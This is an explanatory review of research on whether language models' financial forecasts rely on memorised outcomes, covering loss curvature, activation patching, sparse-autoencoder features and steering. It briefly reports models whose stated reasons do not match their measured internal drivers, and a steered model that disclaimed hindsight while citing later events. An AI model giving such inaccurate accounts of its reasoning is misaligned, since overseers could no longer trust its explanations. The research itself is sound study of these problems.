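Another approach is to examine the model's parameters. The loss measures how poorly a model predicts a text, and its curvature measures how sharply the loss bends as the parameters change. Curvature tends to be high for an individual memorised text, because a small parameter change can stop the model from reproducing the text exactly.

*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) found that averaging over many texts reverses this pattern. Each memorised passage depends on its own directions in parameter space, which matter little for other texts and so have low average curvature. Directions that many texts share have higher average curvature. The researchers therefore removed the low-curvature directions from MLPs in three layers of OLMo 2 7B, an open model with public training data. The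 table shows how much of its original performance the model kept.

| Task | Performance kept |
|---|---|
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Answering factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Answering factual questions from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |

The contrast between the two kinds of factual question is encouraging for backtesting, where the aim is also to separate what a model reads from what it remembers. Accuracy fell most on rare facts. It dropped by 78% on the names of companies' chief executives but changed little on common facts, such as a country's largest city. A single day's share return is probably more like a rare fact than a common one.

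However, the edit harmed arithmetic more than factual recall, so low curvature isn't specific to memory. In one problem, the edited model wrote every step correctly but gave 20 + 80 + 160 as 220. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the original model may have memorised some arithmetic, or that precise calculation may need its own narrow directions. A worse earnings forecast after such an edit could therefore reflect lost arithmetic, or lost company facts that an analyst could properly have used. The researchers also don't claim to have removed memories completely.

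Curvature may not show whether a model has memorised a particular item either. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) studied image generators and measured curvature with respect to the input instead of the parameters. This measure could show when a model as a whole had begun to memorise, but not how many times an individual image had been copied.

### Memorised answers built on inference

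All these attempts assume that recall and inference are at least partly separable. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) give the strongest evidence against a clean division between the two. They trained small transformers from scratch on two tasks and made about 5% of the training answers wrong. A model could reproduce a wrong answer only by memorising it.

One task was adding four-digit numbers. The other used invented facts about people, with questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" To infer the answer, the model has to work out that Adam's mentor is Drew, then that Drew has a crush on Helen.

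The models learned the general rule first. By step 4,000 of training, the addition model gave the correct sum for nearly all the problems that had wrong answers in the training data. It began to reproduce the wrong answers only after step 5,000, and eventually did so almost perfectly.

The model often calculated the correct sum before it output the memorised answer. Du and colleagues used a technique called the logit lens to convert the activations at each layer into next-token predictions, then checked the first digit. After the second-to-last layer, the prediction matched the correct sum about 50% of the time and the memorised answer about 10%. After the last layer, it matched the correct sum about 0% of the time and the memorised answer about 100%.

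Memorised answers also depended on intermediate steps of inference. In the task about people, the probability of the memorised wrong name fell substantially when the researchers removed the mentor's identity from the activations, even though the model could in principle have linked the question directly to that name. The fall was smaller than for correct answers to new questions.

In the addition model, memory relied on inference much more than the reverse. When Du and colleagues replaced the model's later MLP activations with those from before it had memorised the wrong answers, memorisation collapsed but the model still added new numbers correctly. This fits the results of Merullo and colleagues, who removed most recitation while preserving logic. It fits less well with Fartale and colleagues' finding that disabling reasoning components barely affected recall, although their experiment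 involved true facts and a much larger model.

The wrong answers resemble ε, the part of a market outcome that nobody could have inferred at the time. If a large model stores returns in the same way, it may infer from a headline that the news is good, then adjust that judgement towards the outcome it memorised. The same components would be active whether or not recall contaminated the forecast. The inferred forecast might be readable in an earlier layer, but results from small models trained on artificial tasks are not enough to assume this, because 95% of the answers in those tasks followed a rule, whereas daily returns are mostly noise.

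### Which kind of recall matters in a forecast

Genuine inference also uses stored facts, so recall inside a model is not necessarily a sign of look-ahead bias. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found an internal step from Dallas to Texas and another from Texas to Austin. When they replaced the internal representation of Texas with that of California, the model answered "Sacramento".

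*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model recalls that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin, and it infers the answer by combining the two facts. A shortcut that leads more directly from Dallas to Austin also contributes to the answer. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

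A forecast about a retailer may combine the news with the model's memory of losses that investors already knew about. A detector that responded to any factual recall would flag both this forecast and one based on recalling the next day's price.

Memorised phrasing can also affect a model's answer when the model has not stored the outcome. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time*, compared the probabilities a model gave to possible next tokens with how often those tokens occurred in similar contexts in its training text. When counting fruit names, the model used the common phrase "appearing 5" for one of them, although the count was wrong. Familiar wording immediately before the token was the main source of memorisation for up to 67% of wrong tokens. A model might likewise predict a rise because "shares rose" often follows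 a certain kind of headline.

### A proposed patching test

A more useful test would target the remembered outcome itself. The design proposed here, which is not a published experiment, would keep the news the same and change only the activations that identify the firm and the date.

1. Ask an open model whether a firm's shares rose or fell on many dates before its cutoff. Keep pairs of dates, no more than a few weeks apart, for which it reliably recalls a rise on one and a fall on the other.
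2. Write a forecasting prompt that gives the firm, then the date, then a headline such as "Company raises its annual profit forecast". Use the same headline for both dates.
3. Run the prompt with one date and save the activations of the firm and date tokens after a chosen layer.
4. Run it with the other date, and replace the activations of those tokens at that layer with the saved ones.
5. Measure how far the forecast moves towards the outcome the model remembers for the first date.
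6. Repeat the process with the dates reversed, with other layers and with pairs of different firms.

Llama-3.3-70B would be a natural choice because Gao and colleagues have already measured its lookahead propensity. The firm and date descriptions in each pair need the same number of tokens so the activations line up.

The forecast can be expressed as log-odds, F = ln[P(up)/P(down)]. The effect of a patch is then:

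T = s × (F after the patch − F before it)

The sign s is +1 if the model remembers a rise for the date that supplied the activations, and −1 if it remembers a fall. Suppose the model remembers a rise for that date, and the probability of "up" increases from 60% to 75%. The log-odds increase from 0.41 to 1.10, so T is 0.69. A clearly positive average over many pairs would mean the forecast tends to follow the remembered outcome.

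Replacing the firm and date activations at the model's input would have the same effect as typing the other date into the prompt. Changing the prompt is simpler and is a good preliminary test, but it cannot show where the influence arises. Patching at a middle layer leaves the model's earlier processing of the headline unchanged, so any effect must come from information that the firm and date tokens still supply to later layers.

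The experiment needs two controls. The first applies the same patches to the recall question, to check that the copied activations carry the memory. The second repeats the forecasting test with dates after the cutoff. The model has not memorised those outcomes, so s has to come from the actual price changes.

| Result | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| The forecast follows remembered outcomes even when only the date changes, but does not follow actual outcomes after the cutoff | A remembered outcome influenced the forecast |
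| The forecast changes with the firm but not with the date | The model used knowledge of the company, which may or may not include hindsight |
| The answer to the recall question changes but the forecast does not | The model had the memory but showed no sign of using it for this forecast |
| Neither answer changes | The patch did not carry the memory, so the test is uninformative |
| The forecast follows actual outcomes equally well before and after the cutoff | The date conveys something other than memory, such as a predictable event |

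A positive result would show that memory can change a forecast, but it would not show how much of a backtest's profit came from memory. A vague headline gives the model little else to rely on, so memory may have more influence in the test than it would when the model reads detailed news. Varying the strength of the headline would help measure this difference.

A negative result would also have limits. Du and colleagues found that their models spread memorised answers over several tokens and intermediate results. In a real backtest, the headline about Kodak's loan could itself trigger recall of the surge, even if the firm and date activations came from another day. The test uses a generic headline, so it could miss recall that occurs with authentic news.

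### Hindsight that the patch leaves in place

This test could miss diffuse hindsight entirely, as masking can. If the headline concerns a subprime lender and both dates fall in 2006, knowledge of the 2008 crisis may make both forecasts more pessimistic. The patch replaces the firm and date activations but leaves the model's reading of the headline unchanged, so the influence of that reading cancels out when the researcher compares the two runs.

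Choosing dates from different periods would not solve the problem. If the forecast changed between 2006 and 2010, the model might be using hindsight, or it might be correctly accounting for what investors knew in each year. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to know which period's knowledge shaped the model's reading of the headline. They could look for this with sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite activations as a small number of active features, some of which may relate to time.

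## Internal features linked to time and hindsight in forecasting

To detect hindsight when a model processes an old headline, researchers need to know which concepts the model is using. The activations don't show this directly because a model represents far more concepts than it has activations per token, so each concept is spread over many activations and each activation contributes to many concepts. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to try to separate the concepts.

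### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers attach to one layer of a finished language model. Its encoder turns a token's activations x into a much longer list z, and its decoder tries to rebuild x from z:

- z = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)
- x̂ = W₂z + b₂

The autoencoder learns the matrices W₁ and W₂ and the lists b₁ and b₂. ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each entry of z is a feature, and zⱼ measures how active feature j is on that token. *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* (Chen, Didisheim and colleagues, 2026) uses an autoencoder that turns 3,584 activations into 131,072 features.

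Training minimises the following loss:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active features)

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, the second penalises active features, and λ sets the balance between them. Training on this loss leaves the language model unchanged and produces, for each token, a list in which nearly all entries are zero.

The features have no labels at first, so researchers usually collect the texts that activate a feature most strongly and have another language model describe what those texts share. Neuronpedia, a public website, offers such labels for several open models.

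To steer a model, researchers can clamp a feature, which means fixing its activation at a chosen value v. If dⱼ is the column of W₂ that belongs to feature j, the reconstruction becomes:

steered x̂ = x̂ + (v − zⱼ)dⱼ

The steered reconstruction replaces the original activations, and the model continues from there. If a feature has an activation of 3 and the researcher clamps it at 18, this adds 15dⱼ to the reconstruction. Clamping it at zero suppresses the feature. Steering, like patching, requires an open model.

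### Sorting answers with prediction markets

Merchant and Levy (2026), in *Forecasting With LLMs*, looked for features linked to hindsight in two open models, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 27B. To get examples of answers with and without hindsight, they took questions from Kalshi, a prediction market where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. The contract prices show which outcome traders favoured at the time.

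Suppose traders favoured outcome A, but B happened. If the model answers A, its answer matches expectations at the time, and the researchers call it time-aware. If the model answers B, its answer matches only the eventual outcome, which suggests look-ahead bias.

This reasoning assumes that the market price reflected all available information and that language models cannot beat the market. A lucky or unusually good forecaster would also sometimes choose B. When the favourite did win, a model could have chosen it from memory or by inference. The researchers' definition of a time-aware answer doesn't exclude such cases, so the answers classed as time-aware may include some recalled outcomes.

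In each prompt, the researchers gave the date when the market opened as today's date and asked the model to reason before choosing from a list. They asked every question four times and kept only those where all four answers agreed. They then ranked features by how much more often each was active in one group than in the other.

Merchant and Levy measured the features on the tokens of the question, before the model began to reason. The two groups contain different questions, so a feature could differ between them because of the subject or the year. They discarded one candidate hindsight feature, labelled "dates like 2023", because their questions came from 2022 and 2023.

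They also tried to find features in the forecaster's reasoning. A separate language model read the reasoning in segments of about 256 tokens and marked where the forecaster worked from information available at the time, commented on its own knowledge limits, or used later facts. One segment addressed whether Tesla would reveal its Robotaxi before 9 August 2024. The forecaster cited Elon Musk's history of delays, then stated that the event took place in October. The inference from past delays and the remembered date both supported the answer "no".

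### Five candidates in Gemma

After discarding features that seemed to reflect the dataset, Merchant and Levy kept five in Gemma.

| Suspected role | Layer | Neuronpedia label | Useful for steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time awareness | 40 | by and before | Yes |
| Time awareness | 53 | years and dates | No |
| Hindsight | 31 | dates and years | No |
| Hindsight | 53 | years and subsequent events | No |
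| Hindsight | 53 | calendar year durations | No |

The labels "years and dates" and "dates and years" belong to features with opposite suspected roles, so the labels cannot establish what a feature does. The feature labelled "by and before" may respond to deadlines and time limits, which could explain why it helps a model follow an instruction about dates.

Steering did not reliably change the answers to the Kalshi questions, even without the answer choices. The researchers suggest that a model may not have learned what traders expected at the time. Suppressing its memory of the outcome would not supply that information, and the model would still have to answer.

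This null result matters for backtests because a question about whether a share will rise has only a few possible answers, which makes it more like the Kalshi questions than the open-ended tasks on which steering worked.

### Acquisitions and drug companies

Merchant and Levy next tested the features on two tasks with many possible answers. In one, the model had to name the top three firms that a large company would want to acquire over the next two years. They set the date about a year before the actual deal became public and counted the answer as a leak if it included the eventual target. They also counted how often the target appeared per thousand tokens of reasoning. To allow for genuine predictions, they estimated how often a model would name the target without knowing of the deal, and subtracted that rate. This rate was unclear in their earlier takeover test, which used divergence decoding.

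The other task was to name a drug company's main sources of growth in a given year. An answer counted as a leak if it mentioned a particular drug or joint venture that was not yet public. The researchers acknowledge that an analyst could have predicted some of the joint ventures.

Amplifying the time-awareness features reduced leakage on these tasks, but suppressing the suspected hindsight features did not. The researchers call the reduction substantial but show its overall size only in charts. They give counts for one Qwen feature on two example prompts. Leaks fell from five of eight answers to two on one prompt, and from seven of eight to three on the other. With only eight answers in each condition, chance could explain either fall taken separately.

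The researchers considered only steering strengths at which the model kept more than 90% of its original score on two difficult general tests, MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond. That rules out general collapse as the explanation, but not subtler damage. Steering the same Qwen feature at high strengths made the model insert single Chinese characters into English words, which the test scores did not reflect.

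The choice of feature may also exaggerate the effect. Merchant and Levy tried several features at several strengths, so the best result may be partly due to luck. Testing on a new set of deals would give a fairer estimate. As of early December 2026, no other team appears to have replicated the study.

### Later facts in the steered answers

The published examples show that the leakage score can miss knowledge of later events. One prompt asked which firms Newmont, a gold producer, might acquire as of 1 January 2018. Without steering, Qwen chose Goldcorp, which Newmont bought in 2019, and its reasoning cited the completed deal in support of that choice.

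With the feature amplified, Qwen dropped Goldcorp and wrote that it should not use hindsight. But it also wrote that it knew Newmont had acquired Newcrest in 2023, and then chose Newcrest as one of its three targets. The score counted only mentions of Goldcorp, so it showed no leak. Newcrest was also in the unsteered answer, so steering neither introduced nor removed the name.

Something similar happened when the model was asked about Microsoft's acquisition targets as of January 2021. Its answer left out Activision Blizzard, which Microsoft agreed to buy a year later, and put Discord first. Its reasoning had already mentioned that Microsoft bid for Discord later in 2021. An analyst might have named Discord anyway, but the model had clearly not excluded later information from its reasoning.

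Steered answers can also get the past wrong. For Johnson & Johnson in July 2019, the steered model named Celgene as a possible acquisition target on the grounds that Bristol Myers Squibb had not yet announced its purchase of the company. Bristol Myers Squibb had announced the purchase that January. An analyst at the time would have known this, so the steered forecast left out information that was already available and also used some information from the future.

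Merchant and Levy found one Qwen feature that they call "time-confused". Amplifying it reduced measured leakage, partly because the model's answers were no longer tied to the period it was asked about. This confusion seemed to explain much of the apparent success. A simple control would be to test the steered model on events from shortly before the forecast date. A time-aware model should still answer correctly, while a confused one would fail on these events as well as later ones.

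### Why suppressing hindsight features may have failed

Recall may still leave an internal trace even though no working hindsight feature was found, because suppressing one feature may have little effect if others carry the same information. *Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall* (2026) gives a reason to expect this. Transcoders resemble sparse autoencoders but imitate a layer's computation instead of rebuilding its activations. In Qwen3-4B, the study found that general features for years and features for specific years seemed to work in parallel, with some of the relevant features spread over several layers, so changing one would leave the others in place.

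The researchers may also have looked at the wrong tokens. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) kept the steering method fixed and varied only the activations used to build the steering signal. In three models, this choice greatly changed how well steering worked, and the best signals came from the point where the model was about to produce the desired behaviour. A question's tokens come well before the point where a model uses a remembered outcome.

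*Priors in Time* (2025) argues that the training of sparse autoencoders treats the concepts at each position in a text as independent of those at earlier positions. Sparse autoencoders can therefore also miss information that builds up over a passage, including hindsight. For example, they might miss a model's growing pessimism as it reads a 2006 report from a mortgage lender, though the study did not test this.

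A feature may not control a model's behaviour even if it clearly contains the relevant information. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) compared how well probes could read upcoming story events from the activations of four models. The probes worked best on Gemma, but in a small pilot, steering Gemma did not have the intended effect, whereas steering OLMo did.

### Following a date and detecting recall

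The feature that worked for Merchant and Levy makes a model better at following an instruction such as "use only information available before 2018". This supports the idea that having a memory and using it are partly separate. Their comparison of model families also found that greater knowledge of past acquisitions did not always go with more look-ahead bias. The Llama 3 models did far better than the others on this test, and they were the only ones whose system prompt stated the date and the knowledge cutoff.

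But the feature does not show whether the model recalled the outcome in a particular forecast. The researchers selected it based on a difference between groups, then showed that amplifying it changed the model's behaviour. They did not measure how accurately its normal activation separates recalled forecasts from inferred ones.

A feature can be active more often in inferred forecasts than in recalled ones and still be of little use for judging a single forecast. As a hypothetical example, suppose a model recalls the outcome in half of its forecasts, and a feature is active in 60% of the inferred forecasts and 40% of the recalled ones. The chance that a forecast came from recall is then 40% when the feature is active and 60% when it is inactive, compared with 50% before checking the feature. Detecting recall in individual forecasts therefore requires a much larger difference between the two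 groups than ranking features does.

To test a detector of memorised outcomes, researchers could choose features using one set of companies and apply them to another. For each company, they would compare dates whose outcomes the model has memorised with nearby dates whose outcomes it hasn't. They would also include dates after the training cutoff, when any detected recall would be a false positive. This would show whether a feature responds to memorisation or just to famous companies and particular years.

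Merchant and Levy recommend using steering at moderate strength together with unlearning, further training and better prompts, rather than as a complete solution.

### The concepts behind an economic forecast

Chen and colleagues used features more broadly, to find out which economic concepts influence a model's forecasts. They studied Gemma-2-9B-IT, a smaller Google model, with a general-purpose autoencoder published by Google DeepMind. Many of the autoencoder's 131,072 features concern subjects such as cooking or sport, so the researchers chose 46 economic topics, had a GPT model write example phrases for each, and recorded which features the phrases activated. This left 7,278 features, each assigned to one topic.

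They gave the model articles from *The Wall Street Journal* from 2000 to 2021 and asked whether each would increase or decrease one of 14 economic variables. For a given article, let ℓ = ln[P(increase)/P(decrease)]. The contribution of feature j is:

cⱼ = Σₛ zⱼₛ × ∂ℓ/∂zⱼₛ

The sum runs over the article's tokens s. The derivative measures how much ℓ would change if the feature became slightly more active. If a feature has an activation of 4 on one token and a derivative of 0.05, it contributes 0.2 to the log-odds of an increase. This is an approximation because the derivative can change with the activation.

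The contributions varied sensibly with the question. For business investment, features about corporate finance made up 61% of the total. For the interest rate on top-rated corporate bonds, features about financial markets made up 31% and those about the wider economy 28%.

Chen and colleagues also asked the model which topics had mattered and compared its answers with the measured contributions. The two correlated for some variables, but the correlation was not significant for four, including both interest rates. This adds to the evidence that a model's stated reasons do not reliably show how it reached a forecast.

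However, none of the 46 topics is recall or hindsight. If the model predicts a rate cut, features about monetary policy might contribute either because it inferred how the central bank would react or because it remembered the cut. The method identifies which topics contributed to a forecast but not where the model's knowledge came from. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that training data may have affected how well the model's forecasts agreed with surveys from the time.

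### Treasury bills in 2008

The model's worst forecasts were for the interest rate on three-month Treasury bills. Their correlation with professional forecasts was −0.40, and the largest gap came in the 2008 crisis, when the model predicted a rise and the professionals predicted a fall. Given a short description of a housing crisis, the model wrote that nervous investors would buy Treasury bills and push up their rates. This is backwards, because higher demand raises a bill's price and lowers its interest rate.

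Chen and colleagues then amplified the feature most closely associated with quantitative easing, a policy in which a central bank buys bonds to support the economy. The model then predicted a fall, and its explanation was that the central bank would cut rates. Across the news articles, the forecasts no longer showed the false rise in 2008 and closely followed the professionals' revisions.

The model was released in 2024 and had almost certainly learned that rates fell in 2008, but it may not have used that knowledge when reading individual articles, which would explain the original error. Amplifying the feature may have corrected the error through inference, by making the model give more weight to a general economic mechanism, or through memory, by making the events of 2008 easier to recall.

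The researchers also used hindsight when they chose the correction. They knew which forecasts had failed and what central banks had done, then applied the same correction to every month from 2000 to 2021. The Federal Reserve did not begin quantitative easing until November 2008, though an analyst could have expected ordinary rate cuts well before then. The correction is therefore a reasonable diagnosis of the mistake, but not a backtest of a method that anyone could have chosen in advance.

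### Reducing optimism while memory stays the same

Language models tend to judge company news too favourably. Chen and colleagues studied this with 2.1 million Reuters alerts from 2015 to 2024, buying shares after news the model called positive and betting against them after news it called negative. Without steering, the model called 67.6% of the alerts positive. This share fell gradually to 58.4% as they suppressed a feature for positive sentiment more strongly, and suppression raised the strategy's Sharpe ratio from 4.24 to as much as 4.51. Prompts that asked for less optimism overcorrected, leaving at most 0.2% of alerts rated positive.

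The researchers argue that if steering does not change how much the model relies on memory, memorisation cannot explain the improvement, since all versions would then be equally contaminated. Merchant and Levy found that steering some features does change how much later knowledge a model uses, so the assumption that reliance on memory stays the same can fail.

Memory could affect the comparison even if the assumption holds. Suppose the model adds a score for the news to a score for memory and labels a headline "positive" if the total is above zero. Two headlines each score 0.2 for the news. The model has memorised that the share in the first headline rose, which adds 0.5, and has memorised nothing about the second. Both headlines count as positive. If steering subtracts 0.4 from each total, only the first remains positive, at 0.3. The positive group now contains a larger proportion of memorised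 rises, so its average return goes up although the memory has not changed.

Stronger news would produce the same pattern, so the higher Sharpe ratio does not show which explanation is right. Recall is probably a minor factor, because small models remember few daily returns for individual shares. The comparison would be less reliable with a larger model. Running it only on alerts issued after the training cutoff would remove the problem.

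### Features as inputs to trading models

Features can also replace ordinary embeddings as inputs to a separate statistical model. Chen and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, which estimates the probability of a rise, to the previous four years of Reuters alerts and used it to choose shares for the next year. The strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 3.67 with ordinary embeddings, 5.22 with all 7,278 economic features, and 3.84 with only 50 features.

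The result for 50 features contains the older kind of look-ahead bias. To keep the list the same in every year, the researchers ranked the features by their average importance across all the training periods, so the features used in the early test years depended partly on later returns. The result for all 7,278 features does not have this problem. *When Price Charts Rhyme* (2026), which applies a sparse autoencoder to images of share-price charts, avoids it by choosing features on a rolling basis, so that outcomes from a test year cannot influence that year's selection.

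Tatsat and Shater (2025), in *Beyond the Black Box*, trained a decision tree to predict price movements from the features that headlines activated in Gemma-2B. Features for financial terms and ticker symbols were among the most important. A ticker feature could help because the tree learned which companies did well in its own training sample, because Gemma had memorised something about them, or because the ticker gave useful context. Tatsat and Shater did not compare headlines from before and after Gemma's cutoff, so their test cannot separate these explanations.

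They also used features to flag potentially biased language in loan applications and to steer a model towards credit risk when it rated the tone of financial news. Steering raised the number of "very positive" sentences that the model classified correctly from 654 to 953. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Mambas Selective Gate in Financial Markets* (2026) describes another application, SAE-FiRE, which selects features from financial documents to predict earnings surprises. These uses all require features that carry useful information, but the features don't have to reveal where that information came from.

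### How far to trust a label

*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) located a small part of the activations that helps a model choose between past and future tense for a given year. Patching in activations from four-digit numbers that were not dates also worked in early layers, with success rates above 90%. A feature labelled as representing the year may therefore respond to any number that resembles a year, in which case the label overstates the evidence.

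Automatic checks may not catch such mistakes. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) cites work whose title states that automated interpretability metrics do not distinguish trained transformers from random ones. So a feature can receive a convincing label even if it reflects little of what the model has learned.

Chen and colleagues tested their labels more directly by steering the features for each topic and asking the model for three economic concepts. Steering towards derivatives, for example, produced words such as "option" and "straddle". This is good evidence that the features influence the intended vocabulary. An equivalent test for a hindsight feature would have to show that steering it changes forecasts for remembered outcomes but not for unremembered ones. No feature in these studies has been shown to do this.
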